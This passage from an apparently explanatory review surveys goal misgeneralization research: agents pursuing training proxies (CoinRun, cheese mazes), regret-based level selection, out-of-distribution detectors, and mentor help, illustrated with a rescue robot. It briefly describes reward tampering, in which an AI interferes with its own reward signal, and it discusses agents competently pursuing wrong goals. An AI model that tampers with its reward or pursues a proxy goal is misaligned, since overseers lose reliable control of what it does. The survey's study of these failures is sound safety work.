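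An agent can prefer one object to another consistently but only weakly. The scoring also included the outcome in which an agent reached neither object within 200 steps, and this outcome scored higher than the objects did on average. Agents typically did not pursue most of the objects, although agents trained on a wider range of colours and shapes pursued more of them. For many unfamiliar objects, then, the agents' behaviour was closer to ignoring both objects than to competently pursuing a wrong goal.

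Brown and Young developed a method called *latent policy gradients* to predict an agent's preferences from its training alone. It represents what the agent has learned with ten numbers, whereas the actual network has 4.8 million weights. These numbers determine how much the agent values each colour and shape, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its two features. The method simulates training on an object by raising the object's value until it reaches a target, at which point the simulated agent pursues the object well enough that further increases bring no benefit.

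In a simplified version of this process, every feature's value starts at 0, the target is 1, and an object's colour and shape always gain equally. Training on a red cross then gives 0.5 to red and 0.5 to the cross shape. If the next object is a red diamond, it already has a value of 0.5 because it is red, so red and diamond share only the remaining 0.5.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
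| Red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Blue cross, then red diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The toy model reproduces the main patterns in the experiment. The cross keeps its value after training moves on to diamonds. Red becomes more valuable when it appears in both stages. Because red already makes the second object attractive, the new shape gains less value than it otherwise would. Reversing the order therefore changes which shape the agent prefers. In the full method, the agent can also learn some features faster than others and confuse similar ones.

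The method used a single set of 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects, and predicted the more frequent choice in 87.71% of cases. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowered this figure to 79.03%. A version that used only the last stage of training was clearly less accurate, at 77.28% with those episodes and 71.69% without them. A version that used both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full method, so order mattered less overall than its effects in individual cases might suggest. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages far better than random guessing.

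Brown and Young did not test whether places work like colours and shapes. If places do, retraining the rescue robot on victims in side rooms might leave it attracted to corridor ends, because in the simplified model a feature loses value only if it belongs to a competing object present during training. The second stage would therefore need to include empty corridor ends as well as victims elsewhere.

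Brown and Young used one type of network, one algorithm and one random seed for each training sequence. Their agents preferred shape to colour, the reverse of the result in the 2022 maze. They attribute this to their use of a convolutional network, but Langosco and colleagues also used one.

### How an obstacle can separate the proxy from the goal

Most of these tests moved the goal, altered its appearance or changed the number of objects. The agents already knew the kinds of obstacles from training. The experiments show that an agent can pass familiar obstacles skilfully and still pursue the wrong goal, but not that an agent can get past a new kind of obstacle and then go to the wrong place. The closest cases are the permeable wall and the destroyed monsters, which both involved removing an obstacle.

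Two goals that lead to the same behavior in training can also lead to different behavior once an obstacle is added, even if the intended goal does not move. Suppose every training building has a victim at the corridor's end, 20 steps from the start, and another in a side room further away. The episode ends when the robot reaches either one. A robot that seeks the nearest victim and one that seeks the corridor's end both earn 0.99²⁰, or 0.82. Now rubble blocks the corridor, so the end is 60 steps away and the side room is 35. The first robot goes to the side room and earns 0.99³⁵, or 0.70. The second passes the side room and earns 0.99⁶⁰, or 0.55.

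In the terms Abdel Sadek and colleagues use for Theorem 1, the rubble makes a non-distinguishing level distinguishing for any margin below about 0.15. The second robot still rescues someone, so a test that counted only successful missions would not detect the difference.

An obstacle can also make a wrong goal look like a lack of skill. Suppose the robot has learned to go as far along the corridor as it can, much as the CoinRun agent learned to move right. In a clear corridor, this takes it to the victim. When the rubble blocks the corridor, the detour first leads back the way the robot came, so the robot may stay at the rubble. It would then look just like a robot that does not know how to take a detour.

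Engineers could test whether the robot lacks driving skill by building a detour of the same shape that leads further along the corridor without making the robot turn back first. If the robot manages the same doors and turns there, a lack of driving skill is a less likely explanation. The test would not be conclusive, because the robot may still lack the skill to plan a retreat.

Obstacles also give value to the things that help an agent overcome them. Keys were valuable because the chests were locked, and shields were valuable because there were monsters. If a rescue robot trained in buildings with many locked doors, it might learn to fetch every access card it saw and keep doing so in a building where the doors stood open. Its wrong goal would then show up in a building that was easier to cross than the ones it trained in.

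### Does "wrong goal" say more than "poor generalization"?

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a strict subset of generalization failures, so everyone can agree that the CoinRun agent generalized poorly. People disagree about whether it helps to add that the agent had the wrong goal.

One reason for doubt is that a goal is easy to assign after the fact. The CoinRun agent's behaviour at first fitted both "reach the wall" and "move right", but later its critic fitted one and its policy the other. In the maze with the gem, "seek yellow" seemed to describe the agent's behaviour until Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one. Their results suggest that the network had learned one of several equally useful signals, and could have learned a different one with another seed. They call this goal misgeneralization, but a sceptic could say that "the network relied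 on the wrong feature" describes the finding just as well, without suggesting a purpose.

Shah and colleagues also use the term broadly enough to cover an image classifier trained on photographs in which all the wolves, but none of the huskies, were in snow. The classifier called any animal in snow a wolf, and they say that one can interpret its goal as detecting snow. A classifier takes no sequence of actions towards anything, so it is hard to see what "goal" adds here to "spurious correlation".

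Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization is a natural category because it has distinct causes and poses distinct problems. Their experiments offer some support. Training on 100,000 varied levels taught the CoinRun agent to handle new layouts but not to look for the coin. Varying the coin's position helped, as a later section describes. A designer who knew only that the agent generalized poorly might have added more layouts of the same kind and produced an agent that was better at getting through levels but still didn't look for the coin.

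Knowing an agent's goal also lets us predict more about its behaviour than knowing that it generalizes poorly, from which we can predict only a low score. For example, someone who knows that an agent's goal is to move right can predict roughly where it will go in a new level, whatever enemies are on the way. Brown and Young's results strengthen this argument, since a few scores per agent predicted most of its choices between objects, including objects with colours and shapes that were new to it.

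*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that *reward tampering*, in which an AI system interferes with its own reward signal, can also be viewed as a kind of goal misgeneralization. This extends the idea well beyond mazes, and experiments with mice and cheese provide little evidence about how likely reward tampering is.

The word "goal" is therefore best justified when someone has stated the supposed goal in advance and then tested it by changing something else. "Move right" still described the agents' behavior after the wall was removed, but "seek yellow" no longer fit many agents when the line turned green. If a robot has failed only once, at one pile of rubble, both descriptions are guesses.

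Even the experiments that fit this description do not show how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues note that they deliberately designed many of their examples to produce it. They suggest varying features that stayed fixed during training, one at a time, and counting how often the agent then pursues the wrong goal.

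## Experiments on changing the training environments

If an agent learns a wrong goal because some feature never varied in training, the obvious remedy is to vary that feature. Langosco and colleagues tried this in CoinRun by putting the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Doing so in 2% of the levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and higher percentages helped further. Training on 100,000 different layouts without varying the coin's position had not had this effect.

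A second experiment was less encouraging. The researchers varied the cheese's position in every level of the first maze, but only within a region around the upper right corner. As they enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16, the agents got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

One possible reason is that narrow variation rules out one proxy and leaves a similar one. If the region is three squares by three, the cheese is away from the exact corner in eight levels out of nine, so a mouse that goes to the corner and stops will usually fail, but one that goes to the region and searches it will always succeed. The random coins in CoinRun could be anywhere the agent could reach, so any rule based on location would have failed in most of those levels. Like the mouse, a rescue robot trained with victims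 always in the last three rooms off the corridor might learn to search only the far end of the building.

### Choosing levels by regret

*Domain randomization* means training an agent on levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Its weakness is that the agent gets little practice on rare levels, even if it does badly on them. If 1% of training buildings have the victim in a side room, only 1% of the robot's practice takes place in such buildings.

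*Unsupervised environment design* instead lets a second process, the adversary, choose the levels. In the versions discussed here, the adversary searches for levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible policy. Researchers developed these methods to make training more efficient and agents more capable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether two of them also prevent goal misgeneralization.

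The simpler one is a robust form of *prioritized level replay* (PLR). It keeps a buffer of levels, 4,096 of them in these experiments, and switches at random between two activities:

1. It draws a batch of new levels from the ordinary training distribution, lets the agent play them and estimates the agent's regret in each. The agent does not learn from these attempts. Levels with high enough regret go into the buffer and push out those with the lowest.
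2. It draws levels from the buffer, favouring those with the highest regret, trains the agent on them and updates the estimates.

The other method, *ACCEL*, adds a third step. After training on some levels from the buffer, it makes copies of them with small random changes, such as an added wall or a different starting point. It estimates the agent's regret in the copies and keeps the ones with high regret. This lets ACCEL turn one useful level into many similar ones, whereas PLR can only repeat levels it happened to draw.

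Two examples of a flawed rescue robot illustrate which buildings such an adversary would choose. One can take detours but always heads for the corridor's end. The other looks for the victim but pushes at rubble until time runs out. As before, the victim is 20 steps away by a clear route and 60 by the detour.

| Building | Best possible return | Regret of the robot that seeks the corridor's end | Regret of the robot that pushes at rubble |
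|---|---|---|---|
| Clear corridor, victim at its end | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked corridor, victim at its end | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Clear corridor, victim in a side room | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Victim sealed off completely | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary would move the victim for the first robot, which has a wrong goal, and block the corridor for the second, which lacks a skill. It can do this without information about either fault. If the first robot then always drove to the side room, its regret would be high in buildings with the victim at the corridor's end, so the adversary would move the victim back. Only a robot that goes wherever the victim is can keep its regret low in all of these buildings.

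The last row shows why the adversary selects buildings for high regret rather than low return. An adversary that selected for low return would keep choosing buildings where the victim is sealed off, and the robot would learn nothing from them because no robot could reach the victim. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this kind of adversary. In one of their mazes, for most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels in the adversary's buffer were impossible to solve, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training levels. The agents did not learn to perform well even in the ordinary levels.

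### What minimizing the worst regret guarantees

An idealized version of this training finds a policy with the lowest possible worst-case regret, which is its regret under the mix of levels that is worst for it. Real training falls slightly short of this. Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues states that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average true return in deployment is within ε of the best possible for any mix of levels.

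The deployment mix is one of the mixes the adversary could have chosen, so the policy's regret in deployment cannot exceed its worst-case regret. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero, because a policy that can observe the whole level can act optimally in each one. The policy's worst-case regret is therefore at most ε, and so is its regret in deployment.

Unlike Theorem 1, this result does not depend on the share of distinguishing levels in training. With ε = 0.01 and the victim elsewhere in 1% of training buildings, the robot that seeks the corridor's end would pass under domain randomization, because its average loss is 0.008. Its worst-case regret is 0.82, so it fails the new standard by a wide margin.

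The researchers also prove that if an imperfect adversary finds mixes whose regret is within η of the worst, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. This matters in practice because a real adversary has to find the bad levels before it can use them.

### Three mazes with rare distinguishing levels

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds modelled on the experiments of Langosco and colleagues. In each, a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze that it can see in full. The reward is sparse, with +1 for reaching the cheese or opening a chest and nothing otherwise.

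The researchers mixed two kinds of level in training. In most levels, the true goal and a proxy goal called for the same or similar behaviour, and in the rest they usually conflicted. The share of the second kind ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. All the test levels were of the second kind.

| World | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share at which domain randomization became robust |
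|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents trained with domain randomization did well in the ordinary levels but scored poorly in the test. They could still navigate there, because they scored highly on the proxy goals. In the first world, for example, they reliably reached the empty corner. Theorem 1 had shown only that this outcome was possible. These experiments show that ordinary training can produce it even when some levels discourage pursuing the proxy.

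The 2% figure from CoinRun does not hold in Cheese in the Corner, where a few per cent was not enough. The necessary share seems to depend on how readily the network learns the proxy, so a designer cannot assume that a percentage that is safe in one environment will be safe in another. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers repeated the dish's position six times in the network's input and gave the cheese's position once. When they gave both once, domain randomization was fairly robust even at small shares, and each added repetition of the dish's position made it more vulnerable.

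Longer training helped only a little. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, agents trained with domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. When the share was lower, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not match the performance that most of the regret-based methods reached in 200 million. This fits the theory, since longer training brings the policy closer to the best one but leaves distinguishing levels just as rare.

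The regret-based methods did better in most cases. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them were robust when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some were robust at lower percentages. Measurements of the buffers support the proposed explanation. The adversary trained the agent on distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the underlying distribution, except in one case in Keys and Chests.

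The best results came from ACCEL when the researchers gave it the exact regret in each level. It was robust in all three worlds at every positive share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to 0.001%. In the two cheese worlds, a training run draws about 1.6 million new levels, so at that share only about 16 would be distinguishing. So few were enough because ACCEL filled its buffer with edited copies of them.

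The researchers tested agents in one maze from Cheese in the Corner, placing the cheese in each of 122 positions. More advanced methods and higher shares of distinguishing levels helped agents find the cheese in more of these positions, but some agents that did well overall still missed it in some. Similarly, a rescue robot could do well on average across many rooms but never search one of them properly.

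Regret-based training is also slower. On the same hardware, a run in the cheese worlds took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for domain randomization, because the agent has to play many levels just to measure its regret in them. The extra time seems minor for a simulation that runs on one graphics processor, but doubling the running time of a large robot simulation could matter.

### Estimating regret when the agent never succeeds

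Exact regret requires knowing the best possible return in every level. In the cheese worlds, the researchers computed it from the shortest path to the cheese. In Keys and Chests, they had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each level. Designers usually cannot solve every level in this way, so practical methods use an estimate:

estimated regret = highest return so far in this level − average return of the current policy

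The estimate works if the agent sometimes does well in a level by luck, but with a sparse reward, the estimate can fail badly when the agent never does. Suppose the rescue robot always drives to the corridor's end and has never found the victim in a certain side room. Its highest and current returns in that building are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0, while its true regret is 0.82. A building in which the victim is sealed off also has an estimated regret of 0, so the adversary discards both.

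A single accidental success would change this, provided the building was still in the buffer. The highest return would jump, raising the estimated regret, and the robot would practise in that building repeatedly. But such an accident becomes less likely as the robot follows its wrong goal more reliably.

Something similar probably happened in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization and its adversary did not favour distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that distinguishing levels contain few chests, so an agent seldom earns a high return in them by chance, and the highest return so far is a poor estimate of the best possible one. ACCEL's ability to edit levels then seems to have hurt its performance, because the biased estimates skewed its choice of levels more than PLR's.

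Sparse rewards therefore contribute to the problem here in a different way from those discussed earlier, by depriving both the adversary and the agent of information. Potential-based shaping might help indirectly by drawing the robot towards the victim often enough for the robot to succeed once. It would not correct the estimate directly, because it would change the highest return and the current return by the same amount.

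For some simulated buildings, it would be better to compute the best route with an ordinary path planner, because the designer knows where the simulator put the victim and the rubble even if the robot does not. The planner's return would then replace the highest return so far, much as the exact calculation did for the mazes. This would be harder for tasks that involve more than finding a route. Also, a route planned with full knowledge of the building is shorter than any that a searching robot could reliably find.

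### Unseen mazes and rougher ground

Two more recent papers test how well agents trained with these methods perform in unfamiliar levels. Both are relevant to whether an agent gets stuck, though neither checks whether it has learned the wrong goal.

In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) let the adversary choose instructions as well as levels. An agent might have to go to a ball and then to a red square in a building of up to six rooms, with locked doors between some of them. The agent saw only the five-by-five area in front of it and earned a reward of 1 for completing the whole task and 0 otherwise.

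When the researchers drew instructions and levels independently, only 2.7% of the combinations were solvable. For example, an instruction might mention a red door in a building without one. Domain randomization trained its agents almost entirely on impossible problems, and they solved almost nothing. PLR and ACCEL gradually filled their buffers with problems the agent could solve, until these made up nearly 100% of the buffers, and their agents performed far better.

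The regret-based methods lost their advantage over domain randomization when the researchers made instructions refer only to objects in the level. This change raised the share of solvable problems to 83.4%, and domain randomization then matched the regret-based methods at about 91.6%. PLR and ACCEL gained only about 1–3%. Much of the benefit of choosing levels by regret therefore came from avoiding unsolvable ones, which a designer can sometimes do more easily with a better level generator.

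Regret-based training worked here despite the sparse reward and the small number of solvable problems, although the regret estimates had failed in Keys and Chests. This is probably because the buffers at first contained simple problems with few rooms, few objects and short instructions, which an untrained agent could sometimes solve by accident. Harder problems entered later. One version of ACCEL began with a single room, one object and a one-step instruction, and added complexity only by editing. It still did about as well as the versions that started from random problems. Easier levels of the same type may not help an agent that already pursues a wrong goal competently, since practising on them may only strengthen its habit.

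The tests included 150 hand-designed problems. In one type, the agent had to reach a square but leave a certain locked door closed, because opening it made the task impossible. In another, it needed keys that the instruction did not mention. The regret-based methods beat domain randomization by a wide margin on these problems too. This is good evidence that these methods teach agents to plan around doors and locks, but the agents had met both throughout training. Training on harder tasks, which could be completed in several ways, lowered PLR's and domain randomization's scores on the hand-designed problems by about 35%.

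*Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) introduces SHED, a different approach that trains the adversary itself. A *teacher* network uses an agent's scores in 10 to 15 fixed environments to choose what the agent practises next. The teacher receives a reward for improving those scores and a penalty if some improve much more than others. It needs many examples of how agents respond to training, so a generative model supplies synthetic ones.

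Each agent could train in only 50 environments. In one of the three tasks, a two-legged walker moved over rough ground, and eight settings, such as stump height, controlled the obstacles. In another, the agent moved through a maze and saw only a three-by-three block of squares. ChatGPT generated the maze layouts from descriptions of their size and structure. Over five runs, agents trained with SHED had higher average scores in unseen environments on all three tasks than agents trained with ACCEL or domain randomization.

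Each agent in this comparison received 1,000 training updates, whereas the original version of ACCEL used 30,000, so the result does not show which method is better with ample training. SHED's teacher also needed about 2,500 environments for its own training before it could guide a new agent with 50.

The theory behind SHED's fixed set of environments assumes that a small change in an environment changes an agent's score only slightly. This may hold as a stump gets taller, until the walker can no longer step over it. The assumption is doubtful for a corridor, where one more block of rubble can turn a clear route into a dead end.

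### What the designer has to supply

Theorem 2 assumes that the reward is correct in the levels that the adversary chooses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a reward may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases. When it is, searching for high regret can make things worse. In the building with the damaged wall, a robot that takes the safe detour earns 0.19 less than one that breaks through, and this difference counts as regret. The adversary would pick buildings with weak walls and train the robot until it broke through them.

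The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe the whole level, which a search robot cannot do. Suppose the victim is in either the left or the right room, each ten steps from the start, and checking the wrong room first adds 20 steps. The robot earns 0.90 if it guesses correctly and 0.74 if it does not, a difference of about 0.16. If it chooses at random, its expected regret is about 0.08 whichever room the victim is in, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret.

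This unavoidable regret weakens the guarantee in other buildings. Once the robot has reached a worst-case regret of 0.08, it has no incentive to go below that in any other building, even where it could see the victim and do perfectly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that includes this slack. If the level space contains large buildings where searching always depends heavily on luck, the slack could be large enough to permit serious mistakes in simple ones. They mention a refinement of the method that could address this by continuing to reduce regret in the remaining levels.

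Furelos-Blanco and colleagues list related criticisms of using regret to choose levels. Training can stagnate on levels whose regret no policy can reduce, a set of high-regret levels may lack variety, and common estimates of regret correlate more closely with the agent's success rate than with true regret. Other researchers have proposed choosing levels for their novelty, diversity or how much the agent can learn from them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that no one had studied these alternatives as remedies for goal misgeneralization.

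The most basic requirement is a level generator that can produce the relevant situation. In the main maze experiments, ACCEL's edits could change walls and starting points but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary could not find any. In a further test, edits could move the cheese anywhere or swap the numbers of keys and chests. With these edits, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even though the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

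That result is encouraging because the designers did not have to specify which proxy the agent had learned, although they did have to write a program that could move the cheese. The rescue robot's designers would likewise need a simulator that can put victims in side rooms and rubble in corridors. If the simulator can only move victims, training may produce a robot that looks for them everywhere but gets stuck at the first blocked corridor. If it can only add rubble, the robot may become excellent at reaching the corridor's end without learning to look for victims elsewhere. And if the simulated rubble never shifts, the robot would not learn to handle rubble that collapses when it is pushed.

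None of these experiments tested agents on a kind of obstacle that their level generator could not produce. The guarantee covers only new mixtures of the levels available to the adversary. If none of those levels separates the true goal from the proxy, choosing different levels cannot fix the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention two other approaches: describing the task to the agent in words during training, so that it is more inclined to learn the intended goal, and letting it ask an expert when it meets something unfamiliar.

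## Experiments on recognising the unfamiliar and asking for help

Designers cannot put every possible obstacle into a level generator. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that, in open environments generally, some events are impossible to anticipate. The policy itself gives no warning of such an event, so engineers can add a separate program, called a *detector*, to flag situations outside the training distribution. When it flags one, the robot can stop, hand control to a simpler controller, ask a person, or adapt its policy.

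### Judging what the robot sees and how the world responds

A detector gives each step an anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers usually have to set the threshold using data from the training environment, since they have no examples of obstacles they did not foresee. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) set the threshold so that 99% of normal steps counted as familiar. If false alarms occurred independently at each step, a robot on an ordinary 20-step trip would still have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

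An *observation detector* scores how unfamiliar the agent's current observation is. A simple version measures the distance between the current observation and the most similar ones from training. Another uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct normal observations, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of something unfamiliar.

A *transition detector* scores how the world responded to an action. It learns to predict the next state from the current state and the action, then compares its prediction ŝ with the actual next state s′:

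z = ‖s′ − ŝ‖²

One widely tested version, the *probabilistic ensemble dynamics model* (PEDM), draws several predictions from several networks and uses the smallest error, so an outcome counts as normal if it is close to any of the predictions.

The rubble in the earlier example looks like the light debris the robot pushed aside in training but is too heavy to move. An observation detector never raises an alarm, because the view closely matches the training data and stays the same after each push. A transition detector predicts that the robot will move forward one metre, but the robot stays where it is, which gives an error of 1. If normal errors are below 0.01, the detector raises an alarm after the first push.

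In unstable rubble, even a single push may be dangerous. If the rubble looked unlike anything in training, an observation detector could flag it before the robot touched it, so the two kinds of detector complement each other.

A single failed push may also be normal. If the robot's tracks slipped on 5% of its training moves, PEDM might include "no movement" among its predictions and raise no alarm. But three slips in a row would occur by chance only once in 8,000 tries. A *cumulative sum* detector takes this into account by adding up evidence over time:

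g ← max(0, g + e − ν − k)

Here e is the current error, ν is its normal average and k is a small allowance. For example, e could be 1 when the robot fails to move and 0 otherwise, with ν = 0.05 and k = 0.2. Each failed move then adds 0.75 to g, and each successful one subtracts 0.25, though g never falls below 0. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes on the third failure in a row, and three successful moves cancel the effect of a single failure. WorldCloner used a similar rule, resuming learning after the same prediction had failed twice.

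Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that detectors should use this kind of history. They give the example of a smudge on a camera lens, which distorts a whole series of images in the same way. In their tests, leading detectors failed to identify disturbances that were correlated over time. Their detector, *DEXTER*, which computes statistics over a stretch of observations, found these disturbances reliably. Adding a cumulative sum reduced the number of steps it needed to detect them.

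### Easy anomalies, hard anomalies and late alarms

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly. The agent was a deep Q-network that had learned to land a spacecraft in the game LunarLander. The researchers fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs and tested them on 20 runs per anomaly. Each anomaly began at step 166 and could last for the remaining 334 steps.

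The main measure, *AUROC*, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous step a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Mittag and colleagues compared anomalous steps with normal steps from the same point in a run, because some detectors' scores rise towards the end of any run. One detector's AUROC was 0.901 without this precaution and 0.539 with it.

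The table shows the best AUROC for each anomaly, how many steps the best-scoring detector took to raise an alarm, and how many the fastest detector took. A run without an alarm counts as 334 steps.

| Anomaly | Best AUROC | Delay of the best-scoring detector | Delay of the fastest detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sensor readings drop to zero | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
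| Sensor readings shuffled in time | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor readings shift to a new range | 0.997 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor readings arrive late | 0.697 | 322.8 | 72.6 |
| An engine command sticks | 0.919 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| All movements exaggerated | 0.927 | 297.3 | 26.9 |
| Exaggeration builds up gradually | 0.869 | 326.1 | 81.3 |
| Movements exaggerated only when the main engine is commanded | 0.636 | 334.0 | 145.9 |

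Damaged sensor readings were easy to detect, but late ones were not, because each looked normal by itself. Changes in how the spacecraft responded were also harder to detect. PEDM had the best AUROC for three of the four anomalies that affected the spacecraft's movement or engines, and the best average overall, but it took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score from a set of normal validation data, and most anomalous scores stayed below it even when they were higher than usual.

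A lower threshold would raise alarms sooner but cause more false ones. With a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the steps with exaggerated movements, PEDM would also flag 17% of normal steps. A detector that used statistics from a window of recent steps offered a better compromise here. Its AUROC was 0.899, only slightly below PEDM's, and it raised the alarm after 27 steps.

The heavy rubble most resembles the anomaly in the last row, since it changes the result of driving forward but not of turning or reversing. PEDM never raised an alarm for that anomaly, and the fastest detector's AUROC was no better than chance. The rubble might be easier to detect because it stops the robot completely. PEDM did better on larger changes, with an AUROC of 0.608 when all movements were 1.15 times their normal size and 0.927 when they were 2.2 times their normal size.

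Mittag and colleagues present these results as a demonstration of their benchmark, using one game and one trained policy. None of the nine anomalies was a new object in the agent's way.

### What a detection guarantee covers

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector designed to detect both changes in how the world responds and states that the agent rarely visited in training. Five autoencoders reconstruct each new state, given the state before it. Engineers record the reconstruction errors in the training environment, sort them and choose a threshold from the list. At deployment, the detector raises an alarm if all five errors are at or above the threshold.

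According to Prashant and colleagues, this guarantees that the detector catches 1 − δ of off-distribution steps, where the engineers choose δ. For a 95% guarantee, δ is 0.05, and the threshold is the 5th percentile of normal errors. A single autoencoder would then flag at least 95% of unfamiliar steps if their errors were no lower than normal ones. But it would also flag 95% of normal steps. Requiring all five autoencoders to agree would reduce the share of normal steps flagged to 77% if the autoencoders' errors were independent, but the detector would also miss more unfamiliar steps whose errors looked normal.

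The researchers acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate causes many false alarms, which is why they use several autoencoders. A more basic limit is that the threshold comes only from normal data, so it cannot guarantee detecting a change that the autoencoders reconstruct unusually well. Mittag and colleagues warn that autoencoders sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs this well.

In tests on four simulated tasks, the detector's overall AUROC ranged from 0.759 to 0.875, compared with 0.648 to 0.799 for PEDM. But DEXTER was better at detecting random changes to actions in three of the four tasks. The other changes were to quantities such as gravity, mass and wind, so these tests did not include new obstacles either.

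### Stopping before an accident

Detecting something unfamiliar is useful only if there is still time to act. Haider and colleagues tested whether detection came early enough, using a simulated robot arm that they had trained with sparse rewards and hindsight replay to move a box to a target. The arm succeeded in 99 of 100 normal attempts. The researchers then changed the box in five ways and counted an accident whenever it fell to the floor or dropped more than ten centimetres onto the table.

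For each accident, they replayed the attempt and stopped the arm at earlier and earlier steps until the accident no longer happened. This gave the latest step at which stopping would have prevented it. The last two columns show the share of all accidents for which an observation detector and PEDM, respectively, raised the alarm by that step.

| Change | Accidents in 100 attempts | Preventable by stopping | Alarm in time, observation detector | Alarm in time, PEDM |
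|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 83% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 10% | 43% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 58% | 81% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 12 | 11 | 92% | 75% |
| Box already moving | 68 | 27 | 18% | 29% |

Like the heavy rubble, the heavy box looks normal until the robot acts on it. PEDM caught over four times as many of these accidents as the observation detector, but still missed more than half. When the box was near the edge of the table, its position was unusual but it responded normally, and the observation detector did better.

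The detectors had seemed about equally good by a standard measure, AUROC. Their average score for telling changed environments from the normal one was about 0.9. But AUROC does not reflect whether an alarm comes before or after the box falls. It also counts every change as something to detect, although the arm still succeeded with the heavy box in 82 of 100 attempts. When Haider and colleagues counted only alarms that could have prevented an accident as correct, the average false-positive rate was over 80% for every detector. A rescue robot with such a detector might stop at many obstacles that it could have passed.

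### Adapting when there is no reward to learn from

After an alarm, the agent could keep learning until it can handle the new situation. Martinez-Seras, Andres and Del Ser (2024), in *Advancing towards Safe Reinforcement Learning over Sparse Environments with Out-of-Distribution Observations*, studied detection and adaptation together, in generated environments with sparse rewards and unfamiliar objects. They conclude that, when designing a way to reuse the agent's existing knowledge after detection, it is crucial to consider how sparse the rewards are and how the new object changes the effects of the agent's actions.

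The rescue example suggests why both matter. If the new object is a chair that the robot can drive round like any other furniture, its old policy may need only a small correction. But the heavy rubble makes the old value estimates for the corridor wrong. With a sparse reward, the robot gets no useful feedback until it completes a detour, so knowing that the rubble is new does not tell it which way to go.

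Learning to get past an obstacle can also damage other skills. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) describes an agent that can pick up and place objects but cannot open drawers. Its new task is to open a drawer and then move an object. While it practises on the drawer, it never gets to move the object, and the updates to its network erase its skill with objects. In the same way, a robot that spent hours learning to get round rubble could forget how to approach a victim. The proposed remedy is to use techniques that preserve the old skills during further training.

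A physical robot may not be able to practise safely. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) therefore adapts the policy in simulation. It uses disagreement among several critics to detect unfamiliar situations. Adaptation in simulation would help at the rubble only if somebody first found out what had changed and the simulator could reproduce it.

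### Asking a mentor

A transition detector can detect heavy rubble, but it is unlikely to detect that a robot is pursuing the wrong goal. When a robot drives past the victim's room to the end of a clear corridor, every action works as predicted.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether asking for help could compensate for a wrong goal in CoinRun, where agents trained with the coin at the right-hand end of the level learn to ignore it when it is elsewhere. They trained one agent this way. They trained a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, a rule determined whether it used its own action or asked the expert for one.

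The researchers measured how much help an agent used by the share of steps on which it asked. They compared how often agents that asked at the same rate reached the coin. They didn't subtract a penalty for asking from the reward, because the value of a supervisor's time depends on the application.

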